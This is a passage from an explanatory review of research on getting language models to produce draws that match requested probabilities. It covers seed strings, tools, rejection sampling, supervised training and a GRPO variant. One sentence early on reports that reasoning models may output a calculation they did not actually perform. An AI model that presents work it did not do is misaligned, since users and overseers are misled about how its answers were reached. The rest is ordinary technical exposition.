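A model can also ignore most of the string it wrote. The string prompt made QwQ-32B slightly worse on a fair coin, and of 1,000 replies examined to find out why, 947 had strings that began with 7. This did no harm when the model used the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character, so it was again picking a single biased number. In 45 of those 50 replies the string began with 7, and those 45 gave 43 tails and 2 heads.

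Reasoning models may output a calculation they did not perform. Misaki and Akiba warn that the prompt must ask for the working in the reply, because a model may otherwise give a result without using the string.

Small models have trouble with both steps. On a fair coin, the string prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's error about fivefold, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions. The prompt helped on an uneven coin, but mostly because the plain prompt did so badly there. With the string prompt, models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that had extra training in reasoning improved on every target. Arabi and colleagues, who mainly used a 1.5-billion-parameter model without such training, report that prompting methods had limited success.

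### Putting the randomness in the prompt

Ordinary software can write the random string and add it to each prompt, so the model only has to do the calculation. Gu and colleagues found that frontier models can usually do this with supplied random numbers. Misaki and Akiba tested supplied strings on DeepSeek-R1 with 2 to 64 options. A new random string in each prompt made the draws more accurate, but when the odds were uneven, the model did better with strings it had written itself.

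This is surprising, since the supplied strings are more random. Misaki and Akiba suggest that the model writes strings of a length and type it can easily calculate with. If so, a supplied number between 0 and 1 should work better than a supplied string, because the model would only have to compare it with the cumulative probabilities. Foster's tool supplies such a number, and the models in that experiment used it almost without error.

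The same model was less reliable with tools on open-ended requests. Misaki and Akiba asked it for things such as a short story or a name for a horse, and counted how many of eight replies to each request were substantially different. The average was 4.7 with a prompt that asked for variety, 5.7 with random-number tools, 6.0 with a supplied string and 6.2 with the model's own string. Tools scored lowest of the three sources of randomness partly because DeepSeek-R1 often called them with the wrong names or arguments. The models Foster tested are more recent and called a function that takes no arguments, so this problem may already be smaller.

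A seed is more useful for a story than for a coin flip because the model can use it for several choices. When asked for a fable about a lemur and a light bulb, DeepSeek-R1 split its seed string into five groups of characters and used one each to pick the setting, the lemur's personality, the state of the bulb, the conflict and the moral. A program could make these choices only if someone had first listed the options.

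### Accepting or rejecting a proposed draw

*Rejection sampling* is a standard way to turn draws from a distribution that is easy to sample into draws from one that is harder. *Flipping Against All Odds* adapts it to language models as *verbalized rejection sampling*, in which the model reads a proposed draw and decides in words whether to accept it.

Let $q(x)$ be the target probability of outcome $x$, and $r(x)$ the probability that the proposal is $x$. Let $M$ be the largest value of $q(x)/r(x)$ over all outcomes. The rule is to accept a proposed $x$ with probability

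$$\frac{q(x)}{M\,r(x)},$$

and to propose again after a rejection.

To simulate a coin with a 70% chance of heads, a program can propose fair flips, which makes $M$ equal to 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. It always accepts heads and accepts tails with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts about 500 heads and 214 tails, so about 70% of the accepted flips are heads. Each accepted flip takes 1.4 proposals on average.

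The difficulty is that accepting tails 43% of the time is itself a biased coin flip, and models are bad at those. Whether the method helps depends on how the error passes through. If the model always accepts heads and accepts tails at a rate $a$, the share of heads is

$$\frac{1}{1+a}.$$

If $a$ is 0.33 instead of 0.43, the share of heads is 75%, so a 10-point error in the acceptance rate causes only a 5-point error in that share.

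A rejection step can help even a model that cannot randomise. Suppose the model accepts a proposal whenever the acceptance probability is above 50% and rejects it whenever the probability is below 50%. For a 60/40 coin, the acceptance probability for tails is 67%, so the model accepts everything and produces an even split. Its error is 10 points, compared with 40 if it always answered heads. For a fair coin it would be exactly right, because the rejection rule accepts every proposal and the program does all the randomising. For the 70/30 coin, it would reject every tails and always return heads, as it does when asked directly. The method therefore helps most when the proposals are already close to the target.

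A program could compute the acceptance probability and use its own random number to accept or reject each draw. The accepted draws would then follow the target distribution exactly, but a program that knows both distributions can also draw from the target directly. When the odds are stated, involving the model is therefore useful mainly as a test of whether it can randomise.

### Letting the model state the odds and a program draw

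In the remaining method, the model lists the options with their probabilities, and a program draws from the list with the cumulative rule. Jang and colleagues credit this kind of prompt to Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025 as *verbalized sampling*. Jang and colleagues' own prompt has the same structure, and its errors on their 100 survey questions were not significantly different from those of the verbalized sampling prompt.

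The program draws independently from the listed probabilities, so any systematic error comes from the list. One call is enough for any number of draws, but a mistake in the list affects all of them. The method therefore needs a model that can state the odds accurately, which the small model tested by Arabi and colleagues often could not do.

For a request with no fixed set of options, such as a random name, the model has to choose which options to list. If it lists the same five names every time, a fair draw still returns only those five. A longer list helps, and so does a seed string, which can influence which options the model lists.

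### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Must someone supply the odds? | What the model can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program draws | Exact | One line of code | Yes | Nothing |
| The model calls a tool | Close to sampling noise with stated odds | A second model turn for each draw | No, but the model may choose the wrong mix | Whether to call the tool, and how to use the number |
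| A random string in the prompt | Better than a plain request | One call for each draw, with some arithmetic | No | The arithmetic |
| The model writes its own string | Close to an ordinary generator in the best models | One call for each draw, often with long reasoning | No | The string, how much of it to use, and the arithmetic |
| The model accepts or rejects | Best when the proposals are near the target | At least one call for each accepted draw | Yes | Every acceptance decision |
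| The model lists odds and a program draws | As good as the list | One call for any number of draws | No | The options and their probabilities |

A random-number tool is useful when an agent has to choose in the middle of a longer task, and a program that forces the call removes the risk that the model skips it. Misaki and Akiba point out that a seed string needs no tool and works with batch processing, where a developer submits many requests together and cannot answer a tool call halfway through. However, the string method can require a lot of reasoning text. When they tested another reasoning model on random integers from 0 to 127, the results became more uniform as they raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 30,000 tokens per integer.

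## Training a model to produce the requested distribution

Training can change the model's own probabilities. Tools, seed strings and rejection steps leave them as they were, so the bias returns whenever someone asks without them. Prompting is also limited, because even prompts tuned by gradient descent come much closer to some next-token distributions than to others (Wang, Zhu and Shi, *Distribution Prompting*, 2025).

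### Supervised training on the target probabilities

The most direct approach is to tell the model the right probability of every answer. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, did this with the loss

$$L = -\sum_{y} q(y)\,\log P(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the target probability of the answer $y$ and $P(y)$ is the model's probability. This is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, except that one prompt now has many correct answers, each with its own weight. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the loss is 0.61 nats if the model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and 2.07 nats if it gives heads 0.999. In general, the loss equals the entropy of the target plus the KL divergence between target and model, so it is lowest when the two match.

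Each answer has to include an end-of-reply token, because otherwise every "17" would also count as a "1". Ansari solved this problem by including the chance of stopping.

Zhang and colleagues trained aligned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B for at most 50 steps. They used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Before this training, the models' answers to a request for a number from 1 to 10 were as varied as a choice among three to seven equally likely numbers. After training on that request, their answers were as varied as a choice among nearly ten.

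Names were a harder test, because nobody can list them all. The training target was a sample of 200 names of American babies, so a model that memorised it could produce only those 200. In 1,000 calls, the trained models produced 442 to 490 different names, compared with 129 to 225 before training, and most of their answers were not in the training sample. A real sample of 1,000 babies had 714 different names.

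The training also carried over to kinds of request the models had not been trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on five of six kinds of request (names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. All three models gave more varied answers whichever kind was left out, although for countries and fruits, training directly on the tested kind helped noticeably more.

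Llama-2 was then asked for 1,000 fictional biographies. Neither the original model nor the version trained on the six kinds of request had practised this task. A third version was trained on 210 sets of attributes that a program had generated with balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces.

| In 1,000 biographies | Untrained | Trained on the six kinds of request | Trained on balanced attributes |
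|---|---|---|---|
| Most common first name | Evelyn, 284 | Luna, 32 | Hava, Maria and Juan, 14 each |
| Most common birth year | 1985, 764 | 1985, 211 | 1921, 39 |
| Women | 966 | 762 | 487 |

General training made the biographies much more varied, but three quarters of the people were still women. The model came close to an even split only after training on that split. The main measure in these experiments was entropy, which increases as answers become more spread out, so it cannot show whether a model would follow odds of 70% and 30%.

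### Training on named distributions

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used targets that a model can match only by reading the request. Each prompt names a distribution, gives its parameters and asks for one number. They trained 12 aligned models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on about 2,000 such prompts from 24 families of distributions and kept another 12 families for testing.

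They compared two ways of training. The *soft-target* version calculates the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid answers are 1, 12, 15 and 2, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and the model writes one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.6. After a 1, the model should stop with probability 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, write a 2 with probability 1/2 and write a 5 with probability 1/3. Training pushes the model's probabilities toward these values at each step.

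The *hard-target* version trains the model on sampled numbers instead of probabilities. Ordinary software draws a number from the target distribution, and the model trains to reproduce it. The software draws again each time the prompt recurs. One draw gives almost no information about the probabilities, but averaged over many draws, the loss equals Zhang and colleagues'. This version ran for about ten times as many steps as the soft-target version and reached similar accuracy. With equal numbers of steps, the two were statistically indistinguishable.

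Hard-target training uses the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and differs only in its examples. It made models better at sampling, whereas OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 had become worse at it after ordinary SFT. This supports the suspicion that the examples in ordinary SFT cause the decline.

The typical model's error, measured as the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target, fell by a factor of two to four on the held-out families and on new parameters for the training families. Some of the held-out families resemble the training ones, but one has four separate peaks, and no training family had more than one peak inside its range. In a test with four rewordings, the trained models did better with their worst wording than the original models did with their best. When the original models were given the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results,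 only the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, beat both of its trained versions.

Results were less consistent for requests with no stated distribution. Baldelli and colleagues made 102 such requests, for things like a random city or animal, 100 times each. Soft-target training raised Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. The share rose significantly in eight of the 12 models but fell in Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models. Eight models improved on NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both different and good. But the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 3.8 to 2.2 even though its answers had become more varied, so much of the added variety was of little use.

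They also repeated Zhao and colleagues' test of exam answer keys. Soft-target training brought Qwen3-14B's answer keys closer to an even spread, reducing the TV distance from 0.28 to 0.18. A perfect sampler would average about 0.02 over 1,000 questions. The training also made seven models less likely to produce usable exam questions. Learning to sample from a named distribution thus makes a model only slightly better at following a balancing instruction within a larger task.

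The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, with the models' reasoning switched off, taught the models to write less before answering. A combined score over five benchmarks fell for most models, from 0.46 to 0.33 for gpt-oss-20b with soft targets, though it rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B.

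### Training on many draws from the same source

Numbers are easy to generate, but most uses of sampling involve opinions, preferences or text. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled the Spectrum Suite, more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, taken from over 40 sources. It includes people's survey answers, poems of a given form and draws from random distributions.

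Each training example starts with a description of a task, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. The loss covers only the outputs. For example, a description of a weighted coin might be followed by 20 flips. The model has to predict the first flip from the description alone, just as it would if asked for a single draw. For the twentieth flip, it can also use the previous 19 to estimate the odds. A fifth of the examples have no description, and in these the loss excludes the first output because the model has no earlier text to predict it from. The model sees the training data only once, so it has little chance to memorise particular draws.

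Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models this way and compared them with the original base models and the developers' aligned versions. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target (lower is better) on three tasks whose sources were not in the training data.

| Task | Model | Base | Aligned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from an urn | Gemma 3 12B | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
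| | Qwen3-14B | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Opinions by country | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Book preferences by group | Gemma 3 12B | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.070 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.061 | 0.247 | 0.046 |

Across seven tasks and three models, Spectrum Tuning was better than the aligned version in all 21 comparisons. Against the base model, it was significantly better in ten, worse in one and indistinguishable in ten. These figures overstate the base models' performance because the calculation rescales the probabilities over only the valid answers. The base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% for the models trained with Spectrum Tuning.

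Sorensen and colleagues say the aligned models did worse than the base models on every task. Llama on the urns is an exception, at 0.086 compared with 0.124.

Two variations on the method help explain why it works. Training on ordinary questions with one right answer, in the same format, gave a higher average divergence (0.111) than training on an equally small sample of the Spectrum Suite (0.086), so the data matter as well as the format. Starting from the aligned models instead of the base models gave the same average as the standard method, 0.069, although the aligned models had begun at 0.228, so further training could undo whatever alignment training had done to these models' sampling.

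However, the tuned models are poor replacements for a chat assistant. On general benchmarks, they did about as well as the base models and usually worse than the aligned ones. They also often ignored requirements such as "in five words".

### Why one score for the whole group cancels

Supervised training needs either the target probabilities or samples from the target distribution. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score the model's outputs, and developers already use it on aligned models. But grading simulated coin flips one at a time cannot show whether the model produces heads at the requested rate, so the score has to depend on many draws.

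*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common form of RL for language models, seems well suited to training a model to produce a requested distribution because it already generates a group of replies to each prompt. It scores each reply and subtracts the group's mean score to get the reply's *advantage*. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

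Suppose the target is 30% heads and a group of ten replies contains eight heads. The group's TV distance from the target is 0.5, so we might give every reply a score of −0.5. The group's mean score is then also −0.5, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues point out that this happens however good or bad the group is.

They tried to fix this by generating 256 replies to one prompt, splitting them into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. The advantages are no longer all zero, but every reply in a subgroup still gets the same advantage, so training on a subgroup that happens to score well raises the probability of both its heads and its tails. The median TV distance on the training targets, excluding one family discussed below, was 0.55 both before and after training.

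The repaired score also has the wrong optimum, because it measures the error of 64 draws, which includes sampling noise. Arabi and colleagues give an example with one outcome at 90% and 64 rare outcomes that share the other 10%. A perfect sampler's expected TV over 64 draws is 0.106. A model that always gives the common outcome has a TV of exactly 0.1, so it earns a higher reward on average than the perfect sampler.

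### Giving each draw its own score

Their solution starts from a different distance between the model's outcome distribution $\pi$ and the target $q$:

$$D = \sum_x \big(\pi(x) - q(x)\big)^2.$$

If $\pi(x)$ rises slightly, $D$ changes at a rate of $2(\pi(x) - q(x))$. To reduce $D$, training should therefore push each outcome in proportion to $2(q(x) - \pi(x))$, which is positive for outcomes that the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. The model's true $\pi(x)$ is unknown, but the rest of the group provides an estimate. For reply $i$ with outcome $x_i$, the *witness advantage* is

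$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the *other* replies that gave the same outcome. The name comes from the witness function, a term in statistics for the function that shows where two distributions differ.

In the group with eight heads and two tails, each head has seven heads among the other nine replies, so its advantage is 2(0.3 − 7/9), or −0.96. Each tail has one other tail among the nine, so its advantage is 2(0.7 − 1/9), or +1.18. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean of −0.53, leaving −0.43 for each head and +1.71 for each tail. Training therefore makes heads less likely and tails more likely, as it should.

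The formula leaves out the reply itself because counting it would add a term to the average update that pushes the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes, which aligned models already do too much.

Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the mean, the average update points exactly in the direction that reduces $D$ fastest, for any group of at least two replies. $D$ is zero only when the model matches the target. Subtracting the mean reintroduces a small push toward concentration, because each reply also affects the scores of the others. For a model that can represent any distribution, this moves the optimum by at most $1/(G-2)$ in TV, where $G$ is the group size, or 0.016 with 64 replies. With only two replies, the frequencies cancel completely and the optimum is to always give the most likely outcome, which is the failure the method is meant to correct.

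The proof covers only the average update and leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model and its limit on step size. It does not guarantee that a training run will reach the target.

### Why the sign alone is not enough

A simpler score would be +1 for an outcome that is too rare among the other replies and −1 for one that is too common. This works while the model is far from the target, but it fails for rare outcomes. In a group of 64, an outcome that appears once among the other 63 replies already has a frequency of 1.6%. If its target probability is 0.1%, zero appearances is too few and one or more is too many. The same is true for a target of 1%, so both targets produce the same scores.

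Let $p$ be the model's probability of such an outcome. The chance that none of the other replies gives it is $(1-p)^{63}$, so its average score is

$$(1-p)^{63} - \big(1 - (1-p)^{63}\big) = 2(1-p)^{63} - 1.$$

This stays positive until $p$ reaches about 1.1%, which is eleven times the target for an outcome that should occur 0.1% of the time. The witness advantage avoids the problem because it keeps the size of the difference. An outcome with a target of 0.1% gets only +0.002 when no other reply produces that outcome, and about −0.03 when one does.

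The difference showed up in training on Zipf distributions, in which a few outcomes are common and many are rare. The median TV ended at 0.60 with the signs and 0.10 with the witness advantage. On the other training families, the signs did almost as well, at 0.15 compared with 0.13.

### Results on a small model

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that could name most of the common distributions and their parameters correctly but sampled from them badly. They used 80 training targets, 16 each from weighted coins and the binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf families. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor. For comparison, they trained the model on the same targets with a supervised loss like Zhang and colleagues'. The first three rows of the table give the median excess TV. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests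 whether replies follow instructions such as a length limit.

| | Untrained | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets, without Zipf | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, without Zipf | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| 100 targets from new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Training with the witness advantage removed 79% of the excess TV on the training targets, 67% on new parameters and 36% on new families. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times the requested 0.005. Supervised training fitted the families seen in training better, but it lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval.

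The loss of other abilities is partly due to how Arabi and colleagues ran the supervised training. They updated all the weights, used a learning rate five times as high as in the GRPO runs, and applied no penalty for drifting from the original model. They acknowledge that they did not tune the training to preserve other abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained only small added matrices for a few dozen steps and reported little change on MT-Bench, a test of writing and reasoning. These results show that supervised training can weaken a model's other abilities, but not that it always does.

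The 36% on new families is an average of very uneven results. The error dropped from 0.61 to 0.14 on the logarithmic series, whose probabilities fall steadily as the values rise from 1, like those of the geometric distribution. The error did not improve at all on a task that counts the boxes left empty after balls land in them at random. Arabi and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on a single geometric target. Its error on the new families fell by 33%, compared with 24% for a copy trained on all 80 targets with prompts in the same format. Most of the single-target copy's gain came from the logarithmic series and the boxes. It got worse on two other families, and even on geometric targets it was accurate only near the parameter it was trained on. A model can therefore lower its average error by learning a shape that suits many targets, without learning to follow the request.

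The repaired group score did better on the new families than on the training targets. At five group sizes, it removed 25% to 31% of the error on the new families, while the witness advantage removed 34% to 39%, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The evidence for scoring each draw separately is clearest on the training targets and the new parameters. On the new parameters, the witness advantage did better in all three repetitions.

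Rewarding variety by itself made the results worse. With an entropy bonus and a reward for valid answers, the median excess TV on the training targets rose from 0.477 to 0.663. This small model's draws were often too spread out already, so more variety moved them further from the target.

### Opinions and urns

In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on 1,600 prompts, half about urns and half about opinion questions from different countries. Each prompt stated the probability of every answer. They tested the model on new prompts of both kinds, on the book preferences from *Spectrum Tuning*, and on prompts that left out the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country.

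| Median excess TV | Untrained 1.5B model | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Opinions by country | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences, not in training | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Probabilities left out | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The trained model had a lower error than the larger Llama on all four tests. The last row matters most in practice, because its prompts don't state the probabilities, whereas in the first three a program could draw from the stated odds. The model's error on that test fell by about two thirds, even though it had never trained on prompts without probabilities. Training lowered its MMLU score by 2.1 points, more than the 0.8 points that chance could explain, but did not measurably change its IFEval score.

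### When training is worth more than a tool

For a coin with stated odds, the right remedy is a random-number generator rather than training. A generator is exact and takes almost no compute, and the models that could call one came within sampling noise of the odds. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model still had an excess TV of 0.10 on the targets it was trained on. Baldelli and colleagues also recommend a generator when someone has written the distribution down and needs exact draws.

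The case for training is stronger when a model makes random choices while writing a text. A fictional biography contains a name, a birthplace, a career and dozens of smaller choices, and a program can make only those that someone thought to list. Training Llama-2 on names, numbers and fruits made all the listed attributes of its biographies more varied, as well as its free-text descriptions of people's achievements.

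Training can also help when the valid answers are hard to list. Arabi and colleagues tested this with a prompt that names a parent's eight children and asks for a random pair of siblings, so the model has to work out the 28 possible pairs itself. Training removed 35% to 39% of the excess TV, compared with 5% for the best decoding method. It also raised the share of valid pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws from 71% to 93%. This is a simple case because a short program could list all the pairs, which no program can do for plausible character names or story plots.

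Accuracy is also hardest to check on these requests. Like requests for random names, they state no target distribution, so Baldelli et al. and Zhang et al. measured variety instead. Most of their trained models give a wider variety of answers, but nobody knows whether each answer appears as often as the user would want.

Most users also cannot train the model they use, because they do not have its weights. A developer would have to include this training in post-training, and the experiments leave several questions about that open. Arabi and colleagues used GRPO only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Experiments with supervised training have used models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the benefits and drawbacks varied from model to model. None of these experiments followed the training with another round of ordinary preference or reward training, which might concentrate the model's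 answers again.

Reasoning models are another gap in this research. Baldelli and colleagues switched reasoning off, and Arabi and colleagues limited replies to 24 tokens in the main runs. The supervised losses need the probability of a complete answer, which is infeasible to compute when many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. The witness advantage needs only the final outcome of each reply, so in principle it could train a reasoning model with the same formula. However, each draw would then require a full chain of reasoning, so a group of 64 would take far more compute.
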